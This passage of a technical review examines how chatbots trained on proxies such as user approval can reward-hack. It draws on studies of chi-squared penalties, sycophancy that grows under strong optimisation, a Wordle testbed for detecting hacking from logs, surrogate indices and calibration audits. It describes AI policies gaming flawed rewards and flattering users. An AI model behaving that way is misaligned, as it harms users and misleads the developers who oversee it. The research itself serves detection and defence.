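The theorem also suggests a training method. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and this penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker. They tried this on five tasks, each with a plausible proxy and a separate true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

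| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts cost before the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic response | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
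| Chat | Comes from a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, a car learned to stop on the slip road. This raised the average speed because motorway traffic sped past, but the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

The penalty prevented hacking, but only at the right strength. In the traffic task, hacking still occurred when the penalty was a quarter of the best strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength by checking the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

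In the chat task, the "true" reward was the score from a larger reward model, so the result shows that one proxy can improve along with another. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train directly on the larger model because they found that it could be hacked too. They also compared the trained chatbots' replies with the starting model's, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained chatbots won 52 to 54 percent of comparisons in all five runs. With the usual KL penalty, the median win rate was similar, but in one run the chatbot won only 12 percent.

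Liu and colleagues trained policies against the worst case they had derived. In the tasks they report, these policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with the penalty, and similar true rewards. They also found that the earlier method undertrained the neural network it uses to estimate how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Some policies did things the base policy never did, so the theorem gave no protection and the worst case had no limit. Training the network for longer reduced the problem. A developer must still supply the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values for each task and chose ones from 0.3 to 0.9.

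### What no general bound can do

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any correlation below 1, they can construct a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward while staying within familiar behaviour, yet the lower bound is not positive for any policy. Failing to prove a gain in benefit is therefore not evidence of harm, and a developer who relies on the bound will sometimes reject a real improvement.

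The other result concerns penalties on the average change per step. For any correlation below 1, and almost any way of measuring and scaling such a penalty, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalised proxy but lowers the true reward. This can happen because small changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose the old chatbot has a 1 percent chance at each turn of switching from the user's problem to praising the user, the new one has a 2 percent chance, and neither ever switches back. The two behave almost identically on any single turn, but after 50 turns, 39 percent of the old chatbot's conversations and 64 percent of the new one's have switched to praise.

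This matters when developers train chatbots on whole conversations, as some already do to increase engagement. They would then have to limit the total change over the session, which is also what makes long conversations so hard to certify. Preference training on single replies isn't affected, because the change per reply is already the total change.

### How strong optimisation breaks the link

The correlation bound holds for any new policy. For a chatbot that comes from preference training, we know more, because training pushes it in a particular direction. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain in the true reward when training finds the best possible solution with a KL penalty. Written for benefit $b$, a reward model's score $R$ and the penalty's weight $\beta$, it is

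$$\Delta B=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(b,\ \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right),$$

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's replies to a given prompt. Shapira and colleagues used the same relation to predict when training increases sycophancy. Benefit rises if the starting model's more beneficial replies tend to have a higher exponentiated reward. That can fail even when they tend to have a higher reward.

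In an invented example, half of the starting model's replies are poor, with a reward of 0 and no benefit. Another 49 percent are good, with a reward of 1 and a benefit of 1. The last 1 percent are flattery, with a reward of 5 and no benefit. The correlation between reward and benefit is 0.67. The table shows what happens as $\beta$ falls, which makes optimisation stronger. Its last column gives the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem.

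| $\beta$ | Flattering replies | Average reward | Average benefit | Change in benefit | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | – |
| 2 | 9% | 0.99 | 0.57 | +0.075 | +0.067 |
| 1 | 45% | 2.64 | 0.40 | −0.088 | −0.090 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 4.92 | 0.02 | −0.474 | −0.499 |

Moderate training helps users because it mostly replaces poor replies with good ones. With stronger training, flattery dominates. The average reward rises at every step, so a certificate for the reward would rank the worst version highest. The correlation bound guarantees a gain only for the version that helps users. To use it, though, the developer would need to know the correlation between reward and benefit, and a small sample of replies might not include any flattery.

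The damage comes so suddenly because a reply's probability grows exponentially with its reward. An excess reward of 5 multiplies that probability, before rescaling, by about 12 at $\beta=2$, by 148 at $\beta=1$ and by 22,000 at $\beta=0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that errors in the reward enter the loss through the same exponential. They add that preference data record which reply people prefer but not by how much, so even a reward model that fits the data perfectly can have large errors.

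One remedy they analyse is to average several reward models. If each model is right on average and their errors are independent, the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of models. But if raters tend to prefer agreement, all the models learn the same bias, and averaging does not remove it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work. In the chat task of Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly.

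The type of penalty matters when a few errors are extremely large. In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that if the errors have heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without any gain in the true objective. Suppose one reply in a trillion has a reward that is a million too high. A chatbot that gives this reply once in every thousand replies gains 1,000 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. Users would hardly notice the change. Its chi-squared divergence is about a million, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent it.

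Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. A thumbs-up can't have heavy tails, because it can't be wrong by more than 1. Heavy tails could matter for scores without a maximum, such as session length.

### Errors that do little harm

These results apply to training that reaches its optimum, but real training stops earlier. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, two common training algorithms fell well short of the best reward achievable at a given KL divergence. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the path of training instead of its end point, and find that many reward errors matter less than the theory of the optimum suggests.

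Policy gradient training raises the probability of replies that score above the current average, by an amount that depends on how probable each reply already is. If the reward model is wrong only about replies that the starting model almost never gives, training for a limited time ends up almost where it would have with a perfect reward. The longer the training, the rarer these replies must be for this to hold. An error on a reply that appears once in a trillion times would therefore do no harm in practice. Errors on low-scoring replies are usually harmless too, because training makes those replies less likely anyway.

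Some errors in a reward model can help training. When mediocre replies are common and excellent ones rare, training with a perfect reward can get stuck on the mediocre replies for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores them as bad avoids this. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small model to follow two writing instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction far more often than the other, giving it half marks for following just one could lead it to learn only that one. It could learn both when it got marks only for following both.

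For these reasons, a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether gains in its score will transfer. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain with another reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy at ranking replies and the resulting gain stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should be harmless.

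Their theory is reassuring about rare mistakes but worrying about sycophancy, because a model doesn't have to discover during training a reply it already gives often. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in about half of their forum disputes, and Anthropic found it in a quarter of chats about relationships.

### Does staying close to the log protect users?

A developer might argue that certificates automatically protect against hacking, because any policy that can be certified is too close to the old one to exploit a flaw in the proxy. On this view, exploiting a flaw requires a policy to do something unusual, such as stopping a car on a slip road. Such behaviour is rare in the log, so the importance weights become extreme and the certificate fails.

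*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes a small test of this idea. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret word and sees which letters are in the right place (green) and which belong elsewhere in the word (yellow). The author trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play with a fixed list of 156 words, and logged 2,000 games. The logging policy picked a word at random in 15 percent of guesses, so every word had some chance of appearing. The proxy gave more reward for yellow letters than for green ones, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

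The proxy was flawed but plausible, since good players scored much higher on it than random ones. Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy by reinforcement learning failed, even though the later ones increased the reward for exploiting the flaw. In one attempt, the model began to prolong its games to collect yellow letters but stopped doing so before training ended. Training the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued yellow letters did produce hacking policies. The subtlest one took so many turns that its true score fell to 0.207, from 0.245 for the original model. A developer who looked only at the share of games solved would still have promoted it, because that share rose from 53 to 64.5 percent.

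The study measures overlap by the effective sample size, roughly the share of the log that still counts after weighting. This share is close to $1/(1+\chi^2)$, so a divergence of 0.1 leaves about 91 percent of the log and a divergence of 5.7 leaves about 15 percent. The author decided in advance to distrust any estimate based on less than 5 percent. The table's last column shows how often each policy chose words that the logging policy would hardly ever pick except at random.

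| New policy | Proxy | True score | Effective share of log | Unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different player | Same | Same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Worse player | Lower | Lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Better player | Higher | Higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Yellow-seeker, no net harm | Higher | Same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three hackers | Higher | Lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

All three hackers failed the overlap test, as expected from the argument. But the better player failed too, so a lack of overlap doesn't distinguish a hack from a large improvement. The worse player passed, and its proxy score was correctly estimated from the log as low. The author then compared the subtlest hacker with a harmless policy at a similar distance from the logging policy. None of the six measures based on the weights met the criterion the author had set in advance for detecting hacking rather than distance.

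The share of unfamiliar words looks more promising, because it was highest for the three hackers and at most 5 percent for the slightly different player and the better one. But the yellow-seeker that did no net harm reached 12 percent, not far below the hackers. The author calls the measure only a candidate pattern. The evidence comes from one small model, one proxy and one random seed, and every hacker had learned from the same kind of scripted player. Most importantly, the study included no hacker that exploits the proxy with familiar words, and the author doesn't know whether one could exist.

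A proven gain in the proxy could come with a loss in the true score if the logging policy already hacked some of the time. Suppose the logging policy played like the subtlest hacker in 30 percent of games and like the ordinary player in the rest, and the new policy played like the hacker in 60 percent. No game would have an importance weight above 2, and the effective share of the log would be at least 0.70, higher than for any policy in the table. Based on the study's scores for the two players, the proxy would rise by about 0.04 and the true score would fall by about 0.015. With enough games, a developer could certify the gain in the proxy.

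Sycophancy fits this pattern. In the worked example, the old chatbot already agreed with mistaken users 30 percent of the time, so its log contained many of the replies the new one favours. If replies to other users changed little, the effective share of the log would be about 0.74. Overlap protects users against tricks the old chatbot never used, but not against an old fault becoming more common.

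Keeping a new chatbot close to the old one limits how much harm it can do. Average benefit can fall by at most $\sigma_B\sqrt{\chi^2}$, whatever the correlation between approval and benefit. If benefit is a yes-or-no outcome with a standard deviation of 0.5, a divergence $\chi^2$ of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 0.16. To guarantee that benefit falls by no more than 0.01, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0004. But a chatbot that close to the old one could also raise approval by at most 0.01, so there would be little reason to release it.

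## Calibrating a proxy against measured outcomes

General transfer bounds must allow for the worst possible relation between approval and benefit. A developer who measures benefit in some sessions, for instance by checking later whether a refund arrived or a symptom eased, can learn how well a thumbs-up predicts benefit. Medical researchers and economists have long predicted outcomes from early or cheap measurements, which they call surrogates, and some of these surrogates have misled them badly.

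### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A drug trial that waits to see how long patients live can take many years, so researchers often measure something sooner, such as the size of a tumour. In 1989, the statistician Prentice proposed a standard for when such a surrogate endpoint can stand in for the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The surrogate $S$ therefore has to capture everything that links the treatment $W$ to the outcome $Y$:

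$$P(Y\mid S,W)=P(Y\mid S).$$

Two patients whose tumours have shrunk equally must have the same prospects, whichever treatment they received. Researchers check this by testing whether tumour size and treatment together predict survival better than tumour size alone. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, note that this check can mislead even in a randomised trial. Treatment is assigned at random but tumour shrinkage is not, and a patient's general health may affect both shrinkage and survival. The standard is also very demanding, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic.

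A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still fall far short of this standard. After a heart attack, people with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs improved the surrogate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). A certificate that the drugs reduced extra heartbeats would have been valid, even though patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

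A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe several ways it can happen, all of which have counterparts in chatbots. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when a flattering reply pleases the user but strengthens a false belief. Something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, users may approve and benefit more often when their questions are easy, but a chatbot that earns more approval doesn't make their questions easier. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and worsen the outcome in others, as when a chatbot is friendlier to everyone but harms a susceptible few.

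Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, holds only for the people and treatments studied. The patients in the heart trial had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to apply the trial's result to quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

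### The surrogate index

Economists have a similar problem with programmes whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The historical data record the surrogates $S$, background facts about each person $X$ and the outcome $Y$. The experiment records who got the treatment, $S$ and $X$, but ends before anyone can observe $Y$. From the historical data, the researcher estimates the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for people with given surrogates and background,

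$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\,].$$

If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups.

This equals the true effect under two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment among people with the same $S$ and $X$, which is Prentice's criterion with background facts added. Comparability requires that the same $S$ and $X$ predict the same outcomes in the historical data as in the experiment.

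We can apply the index to the sycophantic chatbot that raised approval from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowered benefit from 0.50 to 0.44. Suppose the developer had measured benefit for the old chatbot. At best, given the earlier figures, 79 percent of its sessions with a thumbs-up benefited the user, compared with 7 percent of those without one. The index for the new chatbot is then $0.70\times0.79+0.30\times0.07\approx0.57$. The predicted benefit therefore rises by 0.07, while the actual benefit falls by 0.06.

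Surrogacy fails here because a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the user benefited when it is given to the new chatbot. Only 62 percent of the new chatbot's approved sessions benefited the user, since more of the approval came from people who liked hearing a mistake confirmed. Knowing which chatbot wrote the replies, as well as whether the user gave a thumbs-up, therefore predicts benefit better than the thumbs-up alone.

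Sycophancy can also violate comparability even when surrogacy holds. Suppose the developer compares two equally flattering chatbots using an index learned from an older, franker one. Surrogacy holds because, once a user's thumbs-ups are known, knowing which of the two chatbots they talked to doesn't help predict their benefit. But the index is too high for both, because a thumbs-up for either chatbot indicates less benefit than one for the franker chatbot did. The same would happen if months of flattery had changed what people approve of.

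In the usual setting, where nobody observes the outcome in the experiment, the developer can't discover these failures from the data. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions then have no testable implications, so any data the developer could collect would be consistent with them.

Using more surrogates makes the assumptions more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error. In the sycophancy example, the developer could record whether the user held a mistaken belief and whether the reply agreed with it. The index would then predict a benefit of 0.47, which is a change in the right direction but captures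 only about half of the loss. However, the developer would have to know about the problem in advance and be able to recognise the mistaken beliefs.

The method worked well in a test on a job-training programme in California. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one of its four sites and tried to predict them from short-term results there and historical data from the other three. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate. This was a favourable case because the surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself, unlike a thumbs-up used to predict whether advice was sound.

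### What companies mean by the long term

Online companies routinely use surrogates because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Their standard problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users in six months. They suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions. The long-term outcome is itself engagement, so even a perfect prediction would show how much people will use the chatbot, not whether they will be better off.

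Even so, the experience is useful because it shows how often a short-term gain turns into a long-term loss. The participants thought such reversals were rare. Netflix examined 200 of its experiments and found that in 95 percent of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The outcome's own short-term value is a simple surrogate, and it is often hard to find a better one.

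The exceptions are more worrying for chatbots, because many of them involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off measures against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube showed people fewer tabloid-style videos, they watched 0.5 percent less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. Flattery, like clickbait, attracts people without serving them, so its appeal might also fade if users notice this, though people like the widower may never do so.

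Sigerson and colleagues also report that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same kind. One participant described how a team can ruin a surrogate by acting on it. If users who are active on day seven tend to be active on day sixty, the team may start sending users a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven then rises but no longer predicts much about activity on day sixty.

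Most participants preferred learning surrogates from past experiments over learning them from ordinary usage records. In ordinary records, a hidden trait, such as how much free time someone has, can affect both early and late activity. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to solve this problem. Predictions from such records also tend to have error margins that are too narrow, because the margins don't account for this kind of bias.

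With enough past experiments, a developer can estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox directly. The approach that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on uses each past experiment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Suppose that across a company's past releases, the changes in approval and in benefit each follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and correlate at 0.8. A new release that raises approval by 0.10 then has about a 0.4 percent chance of lowering benefit. For a release that raises approval by 0.02, the chance is about 30 percent, and even with a correlation of 0.95 it would be 11 percent. Most releases bring small gains like this, which are therefore risky even with a good surrogate.

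This calculation treats the new release as another draw from the same pool, which is usually inadequate. According to Sigerson and colleagues, many companies have too few long experiments. Companies also stop tests that go badly, so they have the least data on harmful changes, where a surrogate's failure would matter most. The paper concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

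A permanent change to a product causes a further difficulty because it keeps affecting people after the measurement ends. A chatbot that flatters someone in the first week will still do so in the tenth. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found clear violations of both surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, using past experiments that developed similarly. This avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires many long experiments that measured the outcome of interest, and few chatbot developers are likely to have these for user benefit.

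Surrogates can also reduce the enormous importance weights that long conversations produce. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) weights each logged case by how much more often its surrogate occurs under the new policy, rather than how much more often its action does. If approval rises from 0.60 to 0.70, a session with a thumbs-up gets a weight of 1.17 and one without gets 0.75, no matter how much the replies differ. A separate model estimates the actions' effect on the outcome that the surrogate doesn't capture. The combined estimate is right on average if surrogacy holds or if this model correctly predicts the differences between actions. In tests with data from a music-streaming service, the method was more accurate than the feasible alternatives. However, its long-term outcome is typically whether someone is still an active user a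 year later, rather than how much they benefited.

### Language models as surrogates for people

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues applied the surrogate index to a question-answering chatbot that Amazon runs. Users rated only 3 to 4 percent of its answers. The team used six scores from a language model as surrogates, including scores for how faithful an answer was to its sources and how fully it covered the question. They learned how these scores predict thumbs ratings, then estimated how an update had changed ratings across all questions, including those whose answers nobody had rated.

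The results are hard to interpret. On the topic the update was meant to improve, ratings fell by 0.362 and the index fell by 0.029. Across all topics, ratings rose by 0.164 and the index fell by 0.059, and both changes were statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues regard the index as more trustworthy because people who leave ratings are unusual. But the index was built from data on those same people, so it removes the bias only if people who don't leave ratings would judge answers with the same scores the way raters do.

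The assumptions may also have failed. Zhao and colleagues argue that surrogacy holds because an update can affect ratings only through the qualities of the answers. That is reasonable, but none of their six scores covers tone or flattery, so a more flattering version could earn better ratings without changing the index. The index would then be wrong about approval, though perhaps a better guide to benefit. The team also compared two months instead of assigning versions at random. The number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between those months, so the users or their questions may have changed too.

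They then used the index to evaluate a version that no user had seen. The new version answered old questions, and the index predicted that ratings would rise by 0.029, with a 95 percent interval from 0.003 to 0.054. This is close to what a developer wants from a certificate, but the interval depends on the assumptions being correct, and the predicted outcome is still a thumbs-up.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) tests the same assumptions on thousands of experiments with news headlines from the website Upworthy. The researchers asked a language model how likely a typical reader was to click on each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39 percent of the headlines' effect on real readers. A straight-line correction, fitted to past experiments, missed that effect by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible machine-learning methods estimated it to within sampling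 error.

This case was almost ideal, because the treatments were short, closely similar texts and the outcome was a single click. Spotify stresses that past experiments can never prove that the assumptions hold for an untried treatment, and that the assumptions become less plausible the more the new treatment differs from the old ones. The method therefore has the weakest support for treatments unlike any tested before, which is where it would save the most work. A chatbot trained to be more agreeable than any of its predecessors is one such treatment. Providers also update their language models, so a correction that works today may be wrong in six months.

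### Causal Judge Evaluation

A developer can avoid relying on untestable assumptions by measuring the outcome in a few of the new chatbot's own sessions. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) turn this into a procedure in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. A cheap language-model judge gives every reply a score $S$, and a more expensive and trusted source labels a small sample of the old chatbot's replies. The developer uses this sample to fit a rising curve $f$ that predicts the label from the judge's score. The curve can also account for reply length, since judges tend to favour long replies.

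To evaluate a new chatbot $\pi$, the developer has it answer the stored prompts and averages the predicted labels. Before relying on this average, the developer labels a few of the new replies and tests whether the average residual, meaning the label minus its prediction, is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,Y-f(S,X)\,]=0.$$

If the test fails, the developer either fits a new curve with labels from the new chatbot or declines to report that chatbot's average label. The condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion because it allows the predictions to be wrong for individual replies, as long as the errors cancel out on average.

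Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared the old chatbot, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with four others: an identical copy, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a chatbot designed to give unhelpful, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

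The ordinary 95 percent interval around the judge's raw average did not contain the average reference label in any of 50 repetitions. The raw averages were typically off by about 0.08, while the intervals extended less than 0.01 to either side. More replies would have narrowed the intervals without making them more accurate.

Fitting the curve was not enough to repair the intervals, because a curve based on few labels is itself uncertain. Intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the right value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Landesberg and Narayan therefore refit the curve on many resampled versions of the data and use the estimate

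$$\hat B=\text{average of } f \text{ over all replies}\;+\;\text{average of } (Y-f) \text{ over labelled replies}.$$

It has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, but without importance weights. The intervals contained the right value about 95 percent of the time, excluding the unhelpful chatbot, for which the calibration was meant to fail. The intervals are approximate, so they aren't certificates in the strict sense.

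Calibration improved rankings much less than it improved intervals. Raw scores put 91 percent of chatbot pairs in the right order, and calibrated scores put 94 percent. With nearly 5,000 prompts, only 5 percent of them labeled, calibrated scores reached 99 percent at a cost of about $4 instead of $55. A developer who only wants to know which of two very different versions is better may gain little from calibration, but one who has to check that a new version meets a fixed standard needs it.

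The copy, the larger model and the chatbot with different instructions passed the residual test. The unhelpful chatbot failed, with an average residual of −0.31. The curve had overestimated its quality by almost a third of the scale, so the procedure did not report a level for it. The prompts, judge and curve were the same for all four, and only the style of the replies differed. In a separate test on programming tasks, a model that judged its own answers also failed, with an average residual of −0.065.

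### Healthy weights and a poor estimate

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new chatbots from the old one's replies alone, using importance weights. The raw weights were so uneven that less than 1 percent of the log effectively counted for any chatbot except the copy. They then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score, which raised the effective share of the log above 80 percent. Even with this normally reassuring share, the weighted estimates ordered only 47 percent of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

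| New chatbot | Effective share, raw | Effective share, smoothed | Coverage | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26% | 99% | 80% | Near zero |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | Near zero |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | Near zero |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | −0.31 |

A high effective share means only that the weights are nearly equal. At 95 percent, the weights typically differ from 1 by about 0.2, so the weighted average stays close to the log's unweighted average, whatever the new chatbot is like. Smoothing had removed the extreme weights and most of the information about how the two chatbots differ.

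Landesberg and Narayan propose another check, shown in the table as coverage. They call a reply typical of the new chatbot if its probability per token is above a threshold that 90 percent of the new chatbot's own replies meet, and then count how many of the logged replies are typical. If the share is $\beta$, the standard error of a weighted estimate from $n$ replies is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

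where $\sigma$ is the smallest amount of noise in the labels of typical replies, and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the log covers them. They recommend relying on the log only when coverage is at least 70 percent, a threshold they chose for a sample of about 5,000 replies. Only the copy reached it. For the larger model, they put the inflation of the error at about 24 times. By the formula, its low coverage of 19 percent accounts for only a factor of two, so most of the inflation seems to come from uneven weights among the typical replies.

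The identical copy used the same model and instructions, so every weight should have been exactly 1 and the effective share of the log should have been 100 percent. It was 26 percent because the hosting service returned unreliable probabilities. Certificates assume exact probabilities, and comparing a chatbot with itself is an easy way to check them.

Running the new chatbot on stored prompts removes the need for the weights, but this works only for single replies, which are all the benchmark tested. Continuing a longer conversation requires real or simulated users.

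### Whose labels

The benchmark's main limit is that its reference labels came from GPT-5 and don't record what happened to users, such as whether they followed an answer, learned something true or came to regret a decision. The results show that a few labels from a stronger model can correct a weaker model's scores, which is useful. Landesberg and Narayan say they assume the labels match what stakeholders value, and they treat the choice of labels as a governance question outside their work.

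They cite sycophancy as a reason for their method, but none of the five chatbots was designed to be sycophantic. The unhelpful one was far worse than anything a company would consider releasing. If the reference model scores agreeable replies as highly as the judge does, a sycophantic chatbot will have an average residual near zero and pass. The same is true of labels that users give too early.

Replacing GPT-5's labels with users' measured outcomes would fix this in principle, without changing the mathematics. But a developer can measure those outcomes only after people have used the new chatbot, whereas GPT-5 can label a reply before anyone sees it. The audit would then need a small live trial, which off-policy evaluation is meant to make unnecessary.

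The people who report outcomes may also differ from other users. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan fit the curve to labels that were 30 percent positive, compared with about 51 percent in the data as a whole, and the estimate was too low by 0.14. If satisfied users are more willing to answer a follow-up survey, the estimate would instead be too high.

### What a small audit can find

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new chatbot, which is enough to find large errors because the audit estimates just one average. In the sycophancy example, the index predicted a benefit of 0.57 for the new chatbot when the true figure was 0.44, an average residual of −0.13. The developer would need to measure benefit in about 80 sessions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this error, whereas some certificates require hundreds of thousands of logged sessions.

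The audit can show that the prediction is wrong before it has enough data to show whether benefit rose or fell. The developer would need about 370 measured sessions to have the same chance of detecting the actual loss of 0.06, assuming they already know the old chatbot's average. Without the approval data they would need about 540, so in this example a fairly good proxy reduces the number of sessions needed by less than a third.

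Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. With 50 labels, the audit would miss an average residual of −0.06 about four times out of five, even though an error of that size could hide the whole loss. A developer who wants a certificate should therefore calculate how large the error might still be, rather than assume that a pass means it is zero. Adding a lower bound on the residual to a lower bound on the average prediction gives a lower bound on benefit. With 200 labels, the margin on the residual alone would be about 0.05, more than twice the gain of 0.018 that the developer could certify in the worked example.

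Errors that affect few users are the hardest to find. If 2 percent of users are susceptible to manipulation, only about four of 200 labels will come from them. Even if the index overestimated their benefit by 0.7, the overall average would shift by only 0.014, and the developer would need nearly 7,000 labels for a good chance of noticing. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing subgroups and different ranges of the judge's score separately so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel, but each subgroup then needs its own labels.

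The developer must repeat the audit for every new chatbot, because each one may produce a different mix of the replies that the proxy overrates. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) makes the same point about medical trials, where a prediction with no error in one study may still fail in the next. The calibration is more likely to fail if the developer trains the next chatbot to raise the calibrated score or tests many candidates. Landesberg and Narayan were testing four chatbots at once, so they used a stricter threshold for flagging bias, which reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a biased candidate to pass.

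The audit is simple to repeat when another model supplies the labels, but much harder when it depends on outcomes such as regret or lasting changes in symptoms, which may take months to appear. A company that releases a new version every month and waits six months for outcomes would replace the chatbot several times before finishing each audit.

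## Certifying harm limits or downstream outcomes instead of approval

A calibration audit keeps approval as the main score and checks whether it still predicts benefit. A developer could instead certify a limit on a particular harm, or a rise in the share of customers who get their refunds. If the developer records that harm or outcome directly, they don't need a transfer theorem.

### Letting the developer define the harm

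The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* guards only against a lower score. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to any unwanted behaviour that the person applying the algorithm (for a chatbot, the developer) can define. They call such algorithms Seldonian.

For each unwanted behaviour $i$, the developer supplies an accepted error probability $\delta_i$ and a measure $g_i$, which is above zero when a policy shows too much of that behaviour. The algorithm $a$ takes the data $D$ and returns a policy $a(D)$. It must satisfy

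$$\Pr\,[\,g_i(a(D))\le 0\,]\ \ge\ 1-\delta_i\quad\text{for every }i.$$

To achieve this, the algorithm splits the data. It uses one part to find a candidate that does well on the main goal and seems likely to pass a safety test. It then uses the other part to compute an upper bound on each $g_i$ for that candidate. If every bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old policy. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that this option is necessary because the developer may have too little data for the confidence they want, or may have set limits that no policy can meet all at once.

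The developer needs to be able to recognise harm in past records, but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. A medical researcher can mark the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and a chatbot developer could mark the sessions in which a user got false medical advice. The algorithm then returns a new policy only if it can show, at the chosen confidence level, that such cases will not become more common.

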